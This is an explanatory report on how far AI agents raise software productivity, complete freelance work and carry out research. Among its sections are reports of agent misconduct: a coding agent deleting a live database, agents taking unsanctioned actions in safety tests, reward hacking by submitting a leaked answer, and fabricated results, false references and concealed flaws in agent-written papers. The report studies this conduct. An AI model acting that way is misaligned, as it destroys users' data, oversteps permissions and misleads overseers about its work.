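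METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

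The estimates now point to a speed-up, but both new intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

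For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the others, or 45% of the total time. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps least, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

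METR believes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, explores how much the missing people and tasks could matter. Using assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect, it calculates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the trial as a whole, but does not offer this as a best guess.

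This problem is hard to fix. If METR assigned each developer to work entirely with or without AI, nobody could hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. If METR set the tasks itself, developers could not choose them, but the work would be less like their normal jobs. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

### A company that tried to double its output

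Company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers, and they can cover years of ordinary work. A study by He and colleagues used data from a mid-sized software company on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests they merged into its products each month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

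The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. But that increase also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, such as pressure from management.

To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 after starting to use AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown 1.8-fold and the coworkers' 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.8/1.2, or a 1.5-fold increase.

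By this method, AI had raised developers' output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose about 12% when developers first adopted the tools, and the rest of the gain came as they used them more.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the same comparison gives an increase of 22%. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods count some of AI's effect as part of the general rise in output in early 2026.

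The growth with use is also hard to interpret, because developers who write more code have more chances to use AI. Similarly, the 16,223 engineers in a Microsoft study that He and colleagues cite produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but those may have been their busiest weeks.

Developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pull requests to meet a target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how valuable the extra code was, though the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs grew even faster than the total.

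Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain why Becker and colleagues saw no benefit in mature projects, although the company's newer code also used more modern technology, which could also account for the larger gain.

The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output grew much less, so its spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold.

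### Who checks the additional code

Pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to software.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

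Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Even so, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly.

These figures are weak evidence that quality held up. A high merge rate means less when reviewers are less strict. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so counting reversals misses undiscovered faults and code that works but will be difficult to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, because it had generous budgets and many new projects.

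Human review is also less common for some AI-written code in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones.

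That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a small number of very active people. The review rate fell below 30% among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. AI does not explain all of the difference, because this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

### Why code increases faster than finished software

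In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software from the first line of code to publication. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new AI user with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI when the new user started were probably using it privately.

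The table shows activity after adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done), relative to activity without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions of the software) | 1.3 |

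Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do. Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and can review twelve. If AI lets it write 28, the team can review only twelve of them, so its output rises by 20% instead of 180%. To release more, it has to review faster, hire reviewers or accept less careful reviews.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that extra code is useless without extra human work, and a high elasticity means that code can largely make up for missing human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25. In a standard production function with that elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, output is

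Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code from the previous stage and H is the human effort at the next one. Both start at 1, so Y does too. If AI doubles A while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are chosen for simplicity, but with any weights, an elasticity this low puts a ceiling on what more code alone can achieve. The ceiling rises if AI also takes over some of the later work.

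Counts of commits and releases are imperfect measures of work. The number of releases understates the gain if a project puts more improvements into each one. Line counts probably overstate the gain, because an agent can write far more lines than a person would for the same feature.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at the apps released to the public in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones; the data fit either explanation.

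The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. The study was not randomised, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that users were pulling ahead before they adopted AI, but this can't rule out a change that began at the same time as adoption.

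### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete whole jobs that clients once paid people to do. Its 240 projects come from 358 Upwork freelancers and include floor plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

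When the index launched in 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a top score of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of 240 projects, and given sampling error alone, its true success rate could be between about 12% and 21%. Agents built on newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

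Not all of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. The agents at launch could spend up to $30 on a project, while later ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The later agents also had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours to work, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in much the same harness, so the difference between their scores is better evidence of progress in models than the overall increase.

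Agents are not yet good enough to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for earlier models matched that of human graders. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still bad at using 3D software.

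The results also limit what readers can infer about other jobs from METR's time horizons. The agents METR tested succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but on the freelance projects, agents' success rate did not fall with project length. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A client therefore could not use an agent's horizon on software tasks to decide which of these projects to give it.

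Poor quality was the most common fault in the early results, affecting 45.6% of failed projects. Incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon, affected 35.7%. Scale Labs also found corrupt or empty files, and houses whose design changed from one view to the next.

Work that fails on the index can still be useful. A designer might save hours by correcting a flawed floor plan, but the index counts that plan the same as an empty file. But even a very high score would not show that agents could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and every project comes with a complete brief and the necessary files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make this objection to several tests of paid work, arguing that the tasks are so self-contained that high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

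### How companies keep agents dependable

Businesses already use agents that would fail too often if left alone, mostly by limiting what the agents can do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. They analysed the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. The data come from April to November 2025.

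In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Frequent checks keep errors from adding up over a long task. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a person reviews its work after every ten, a 100-step task will need ten reviews. On average, about one of them will find a mistake, which the person can correct before the agent continues.

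Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step but can't skip or add steps.

Other restrictions reduce the harm a mistake can do. One team's agent diagnoses faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but it has no permission to change anything. Other agents work in an isolated copy of a system, and their changes must pass fixed checks before they reach the real one. Some agents have the same access rights as the employee using them. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own staff, who can spot errors before customers see them.

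Most teams rely on people to judge the results. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human review and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside human review. Some teams send an expert every answer that the model judges with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because the model can be confident and wrong. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks.

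Teams also found that switching to a better model could make an agent perform worse. An agent's instructions and checks suit the way a particular model behaves, and a replacement may respond to them differently. Some companies therefore kept the old model running alongside the new one.

The sample probably over-represents agents that work. Pan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and excluded systems that were not yet in use or had been retired. They also did not compare restricted agents with unrestricted ones, so the study shows how developers try to make agents dependable but does not measure how much each restriction helps. They advise treating the percentages as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

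Practice may have changed since 2025, at least in software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviews overtook human reviews within months of the new target, and the company later began approving some changes automatically. Software suits automated review better than most work does because tests can catch some errors immediately. An agent that prepares insurance requests has no such immediate check, so a mistake may go unnoticed until an insurer refuses to pay.

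### Surveys

Surveys reach many more businesses than researchers could study closely, and they are useful for finding out whether people use AI. In one survey that He and colleagues cite, over 70% of developers said they used it daily in 2026. Surveys are much less useful for finding out how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's first trial showed.

The economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom reported that AI had had little measurable impact on their firms so far. Bloom describes the result in a press release from Upwork (2026), a company he advises. The question was about AI in general, so the result is weak evidence about agents. Executives may also see no effect because their firms have no good measure of it, or because only a few teams benefit so far.

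According to the same release, freelancers who do AI work on Upwork earn 34% more an hour than those who don't. That figure comes from the company's own platform, and Upwork has an interest in making AI skills look valuable because it earns its money from freelance work. People with scarce skills, who would earn more anyway, may also be more likely to take on AI work.

### Incidents

A single incident can prove that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory. In 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database when nobody wanted it to. The incident doesn't show how often agents with similar access do this, because nobody has counted how many times they worked without harm. Press reports can't supply that number, since uneventful work isn't news. Companies may also keep some failures to themselves.

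Tests with a known number of runs give a better estimate of how often agents take unsanctioned actions. In July 2026, agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute took such actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. The rate may differ in an office, where an agent may have different tools, instructions and supervision. An unsanctioned action can also be anything from a trivial overstep to a serious breach.

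A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a 0.3% chance of a disaster on each run will get through 1,000 runs without one about 5% of the time. A company with 1,000 uneventful runs can therefore be fairly confident only that the risk per run is below 0.3%. At 10,000 runs a month, that would still allow an average of up to 30 disasters. If the company takes away the agent's permission to delete data, it doesn't have to estimate how often the agent would misuse that permission.

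## Controlled tests of agents doing research

Researchers choose a question, design a study, run the experiments, interpret the results, write a paper and check it for mistakes. An agent may be good at running experiments but bad at choosing them, so a test of research ability is most useful when it shows which steps the agent got wrong.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide most earlier tests into two groups. In one, a program scores the agent's result against a fixed measure, such as how quickly a model trains. In the other, peer reviewers judge the agent's paper without knowing who wrote it. A score or an acceptance shows little about which stages of the research the agent handled well.

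### Tasks with a clear score

Agents have beaten people at some research tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, in which agents looked for better ways to use a weaker model to supervise a strong model's training. A program scored each method by the trained model's performance, and Anthropic reported that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly.

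When a program can score its results, an agent doesn't need to judge its own ideas, because it can try hundreds of changes and keep those that raise the score. If one change in 50 helps, an agent that tries 500 will find about ten, even if it can't predict which ones will help. No program can score progress on an open question, such as whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits. The agent has to decide what would count as an answer, whether a failed experiment refutes an idea or was just too small, and when to start again. Success on scored tasks is weak evidence that it can make these decisions.

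*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that agents from early 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks with short time limits, but worse on tasks with long ones.

Scored research tasks are also open to reward hacking. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to learn from examples how to solve differential equations. The task's documentation happened to mention the exact solution to one of the equations, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without opening the training data, and its error was almost zero.

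### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have memorised the findings or looked them up. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

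One question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights (its internal numbers). The other, from a team that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was how to design an alarm that goes off when new data make a model less accurate. The model in question makes predictions from tables of data, and the agent's alarm had to exploit something specific to this type of model.

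For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 and the OpenClaw harness had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a budget for graphics processors and full access to the web. It could ask a second agent and three outside AI tools to review its drafts. Kirgis and colleagues gave no scientific help and stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

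| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, and a few minor findings interested the reviewers. But neither paper made substantial progress on its question. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

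### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why the papers were so weak, and identified five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The agent designing the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no internal signal could be useful. Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

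The agents also lacked creativity in responding to criticism. The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws the human reviewers later raised, including hand-picked test data. A researcher might have found better data or designed a stronger experiment, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. The alarm paper went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and the reviewers gave it a weak reject each time.

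When an approach failed, the agents did not start over. The agent designing the alarm considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing for a negative result instead of looking for another approach.

Both agents had a poor sense of time and money. They could check their budgets at any time, yet both left more than half of the model budget unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

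Finally, the agents stopped following their instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent could also get one review from the best outside tool, but only one agent did. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that instructions get lost when the harness condenses a long record.

### The limits of two case studies

To check whether the model or harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. Sol also managed its budget badly, but in a different way. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found and used a real dataset, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new.

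Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could answer 30% of such questions would fail both of two randomly chosen ones about half the time (0.7² = 49%). The logs are more informative than the two rejections because the same failures recurred across models and questions.

The graders, who were co-authors of the study, also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. They have released the reviews and the logs that they can make public so that others can check their conclusions.

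No human team had to answer the same questions in six days, so the study doesn't show how people would have done under that limit. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had found no answer, which may have encouraged the negative results.

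Newer models might do better. The study did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in AI research. They also acknowledge that if enough of the work can be reduced to improving a score, AI companies may not need agents that can do open-ended research.

### Failures at each stage

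Fei and colleagues covered far more tasks in less depth. Their test, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers from seven scientific fields. Each task describes what was already known and what remained puzzling, but not the paper's solution. Seventy tasks are open-ended and 30 have a score. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs.

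Experts read some of the runs and defined 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then checked the code, logs, data and report from every run for these failures and found about 16 kinds per run on average. The table lists some of the common ones.

| Stage | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Measures something other than what the task requires | 68.1% |
| Design | Experiment does not test the stated hypothesis | 52.5% |
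| Literature search | Search is too shallow | 54.9% |
| Experiment | Code differs from the method described | 72.1% |
| Experiment | Validation is circular or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Interpretation | Method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| Write-up | Claims too much and hides negative results | 78.1% |
| Checking | Agent finds a serious flaw but does not correct it | 82.5% |

Engineering faults, such as crashes and broken commands, made up only 7.9% of the failures, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw.

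In the most common failure, the agent noticed a serious flaw and left it in. In a study of heating and cooling demand, the agent realised that the baseline it was using for comparison was broken. The fix needed one line of code, but the agent did not make it and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim. Desktop agents similarly identified a mistake but left its consequences in place. Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness could reject a report until the agent has fixed any serious flaw it finds. That would not help an agent that never thinks of a second hypothesis, because its records would contain nothing to flag.

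Agents could also identify the most important problem and then work on another. One task was scored by the average improvement on six problems, and the agent scored −12.1 on one of them, which pulled the average down to −2.03. It named this problem as the main one and made one unsuccessful attempt at it. It then turned to a problem it had already solved well and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, while halving the −12.1 would have added 1.0.

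The AI judge was fairly accurate. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the experts agreed with 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found 81% of the failures the experts had identified. The experts had refined their definitions on the same 50 runs, so the judge may be less accurate on others. The 800 runs also include no human researchers, who sometimes overstate their results too, so the percentages show where agents' work is weak but not how much weaker it is than people's.

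Fei and colleagues attribute the shared failures to the models rather than the harnesses, but their design can't separate the two. Each model ran in only one harness, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code.

### Fabricated results

Some agents report results they never obtained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested for this with ResearchArena, in which three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science. The agents received only a field and short guidelines, and chose their own research ideas. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

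Two of the researchers checked every paper against the agent's files, comparing the reported numbers with the saved results and logs, and the described method with the code. AI reviewers with read-only access to the files looked up the references in online databases.

| Agent | Paper does not match the files | False references | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
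| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. Codex's papers mostly matched the files, but it often described them as pilot studies and tested too little to support a firm conclusion.

The table's first two columns also include faults less serious than fabrication. A paper counts as a mismatch if it reports a setting that differs from the one in the code, and a reference counts as false if its bibliographic details are wrong. Carelessness could explain some of these cases.

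How often agents fabricate results depends heavily on the model. In AutoResearchEval, the judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-max. Claims that the agent's own work did not support were about equally common in all eight systems, so even the conclusions of a model that rarely invents data need to be checked.

Checks during the work can catch some fabrication. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five before the final draft.

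The papers in ResearchArena had weaknesses besides fabrication, and none of the 117 met the standard of a leading conference. More computing power did not help. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight much faster processors for the fields that needed them, the average score from reviewers who saw its files fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

### Choosing the question

Judging a research idea before anyone has tried it can be misleading. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. After experts carried out both sets, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers preferred the human projects.

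*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested an agent that chose its own questions and turned them into five finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty low. In trial runs, the one or two sentences people wrote to set the agent's field had a large influence on the kind of research it did.

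The largest experiment of this kind took place on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. According to Times Higher Education, people chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses.

According to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, the organisers had two AI models score 202 of the agents' papers and comparable recent human preprints, without telling the models which were which.

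| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

In a separate comparison, only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. It is unclear from the press reports whether people or AI models classified the papers. If the classification is right, the judges' novelty scores, which differ by only 0.4 points, greatly understate the difference in novelty.

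The high scores for rigour are also doubtful, because the organisers found that agents overlooked errors in experimental code when they judged manuscripts by the text alone.

The comparison may also be unfair to the agents, because people seldom write up a study they think adds nothing new. But the agents may have had more human help than was reported. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories reported their own involvement and that nobody fully verified it. The experiment covered only computational research, so it can't show how agents would do in laboratory experiments, where some of the best-known claims of AI-led discovery come from.

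### Peer review as a test

Several developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers have no stake in the systems' success. The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with academic researchers. It generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about machine learning. In 2025, the developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

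One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would probably have been enough for acceptance. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that people had picked the most promising papers to submit, partly by checking that the code ran correctly. The developers themselves said that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

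The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If each of the three papers had the same chance as an average workshop submission, there would be a 97% chance of at least one getting in. The system can produce a passable workshop paper, but only one of its three was accepted, which is below the workshop's usual rate even though people had selected the papers.

*Nature* published a paper about the system in March 2026, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). That paper is the developers' description of the system, so its acceptance is not evidence of the quality of the papers the system writes.

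Other systems have had papers accepted, with varying amounts of human help. A conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Intology's system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

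Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak test even for human research. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers also have little time and are not expected to check every detail.

With such an inconsistent process, a developer can get a weak paper accepted by submitting many. If each has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Generating papers costs little, and the developer can announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. As with other discovery claims, readers then don't know how many attempts were made.

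### AI reviewers

Researchers increasingly use AI to review AI-written papers, which is cheaper but adds another source of error. Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a tool that reads a manuscript and scores it on ICLR's scale, on 200 human-written papers already known to have been accepted or rejected. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 6.54 on average and the rejected ones 5.02. The tool's averages were 5.59 and 5.34, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

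Zhang and colleagues also read the tool's comments and judged whether each amounted to a recommendation to accept. By this measure, the tool would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer scored slightly higher, with 69% on older ICLR papers and 66% on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training.

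The Stanford tool gave Claude Code's papers in ResearchArena an average of 5.45, slightly above its average for human submissions. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files behind the papers, the average fell by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both methods score agents' papers higher than human reviewers would, partly because AI reviewers give credit for honestly reporting a negative result even when the study is too small to support it.

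The same tool misled the agents in the shadow evaluations. It recommended accepting early drafts that the other AI reviewers criticised heavily, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it can recognise good work or rejects everything.

Passing an AI review does not rule out fabrication. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems, in which ten passed automated review and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, the organisers used AI reviewers to reduce 315 submissions to 80, and people helped choose the final 48. One prize-winning paper examined whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers, according to Smithsonian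 magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*.

AI reviewers do better when they can inspect and run the code. In AutoResearchEval, a model that read only a run's transcript found 64% of the failures experts had identified, while the judge with access to all the files found 81%. In the alphaXiv experiment, rerunning code and checking data to test important criticisms reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Báo Mới does not specify whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', but either way, reading alone had led to the wrong conclusion about half the time.

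Outsiders often lack the files needed for such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of 24 automated research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. Only 38% of the systems had any reported method for checking that their findings were new.

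## Discovery claims in mathematics

Outsiders can check a claimed discovery more easily in mathematics than in any other field. A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a reader doesn't need a laboratory or access to the system that wrote it. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check every step. Until recently, few proofs were written in Lean, because the work was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI systems now do much of that work, and companies often publish a Lean version with the ordinary paper.

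A computer check still settles only one of the four assertions in a discovery claim: that the result is correct. It can't show that the result is new, as OpenAI learned in October 2025.

### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of Paul Erdős's problems are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that solved these ten. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the work, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions.

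If the published proofs were sound, Lean versions of all ten would have passed the computer check. The claim failed on novelty and independence because other mathematicians had already proved the results. GPT-5 was still useful, because it found solutions that Bloom himself had missed. An old solution can be hard to find if its author used different terms or proved the result while working on something else. Asking Bloom before the announcement would probably have prevented the mistake.

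### What a Lean check guarantees

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. Authors can leave a gap with the keyword `sorry`, or add an axiom that assumes what they need, so reviewers first check that the proof relies on neither. If the proof passes both checks, the formal statement is almost certainly true.

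Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement is equivalent to the original problem. In January 2026, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed an earlier claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smooth fluid flow stays smooth forever. The claim relied on a formal statement from a public collection. One member, Tomas Skrivan, remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated and thought the statement was wrong. Such errors can make a hard problem trivial. For example, if the formal statement required only that the flow stay smooth for some short time, it could be proved with methods that mathematicians have had for decades.

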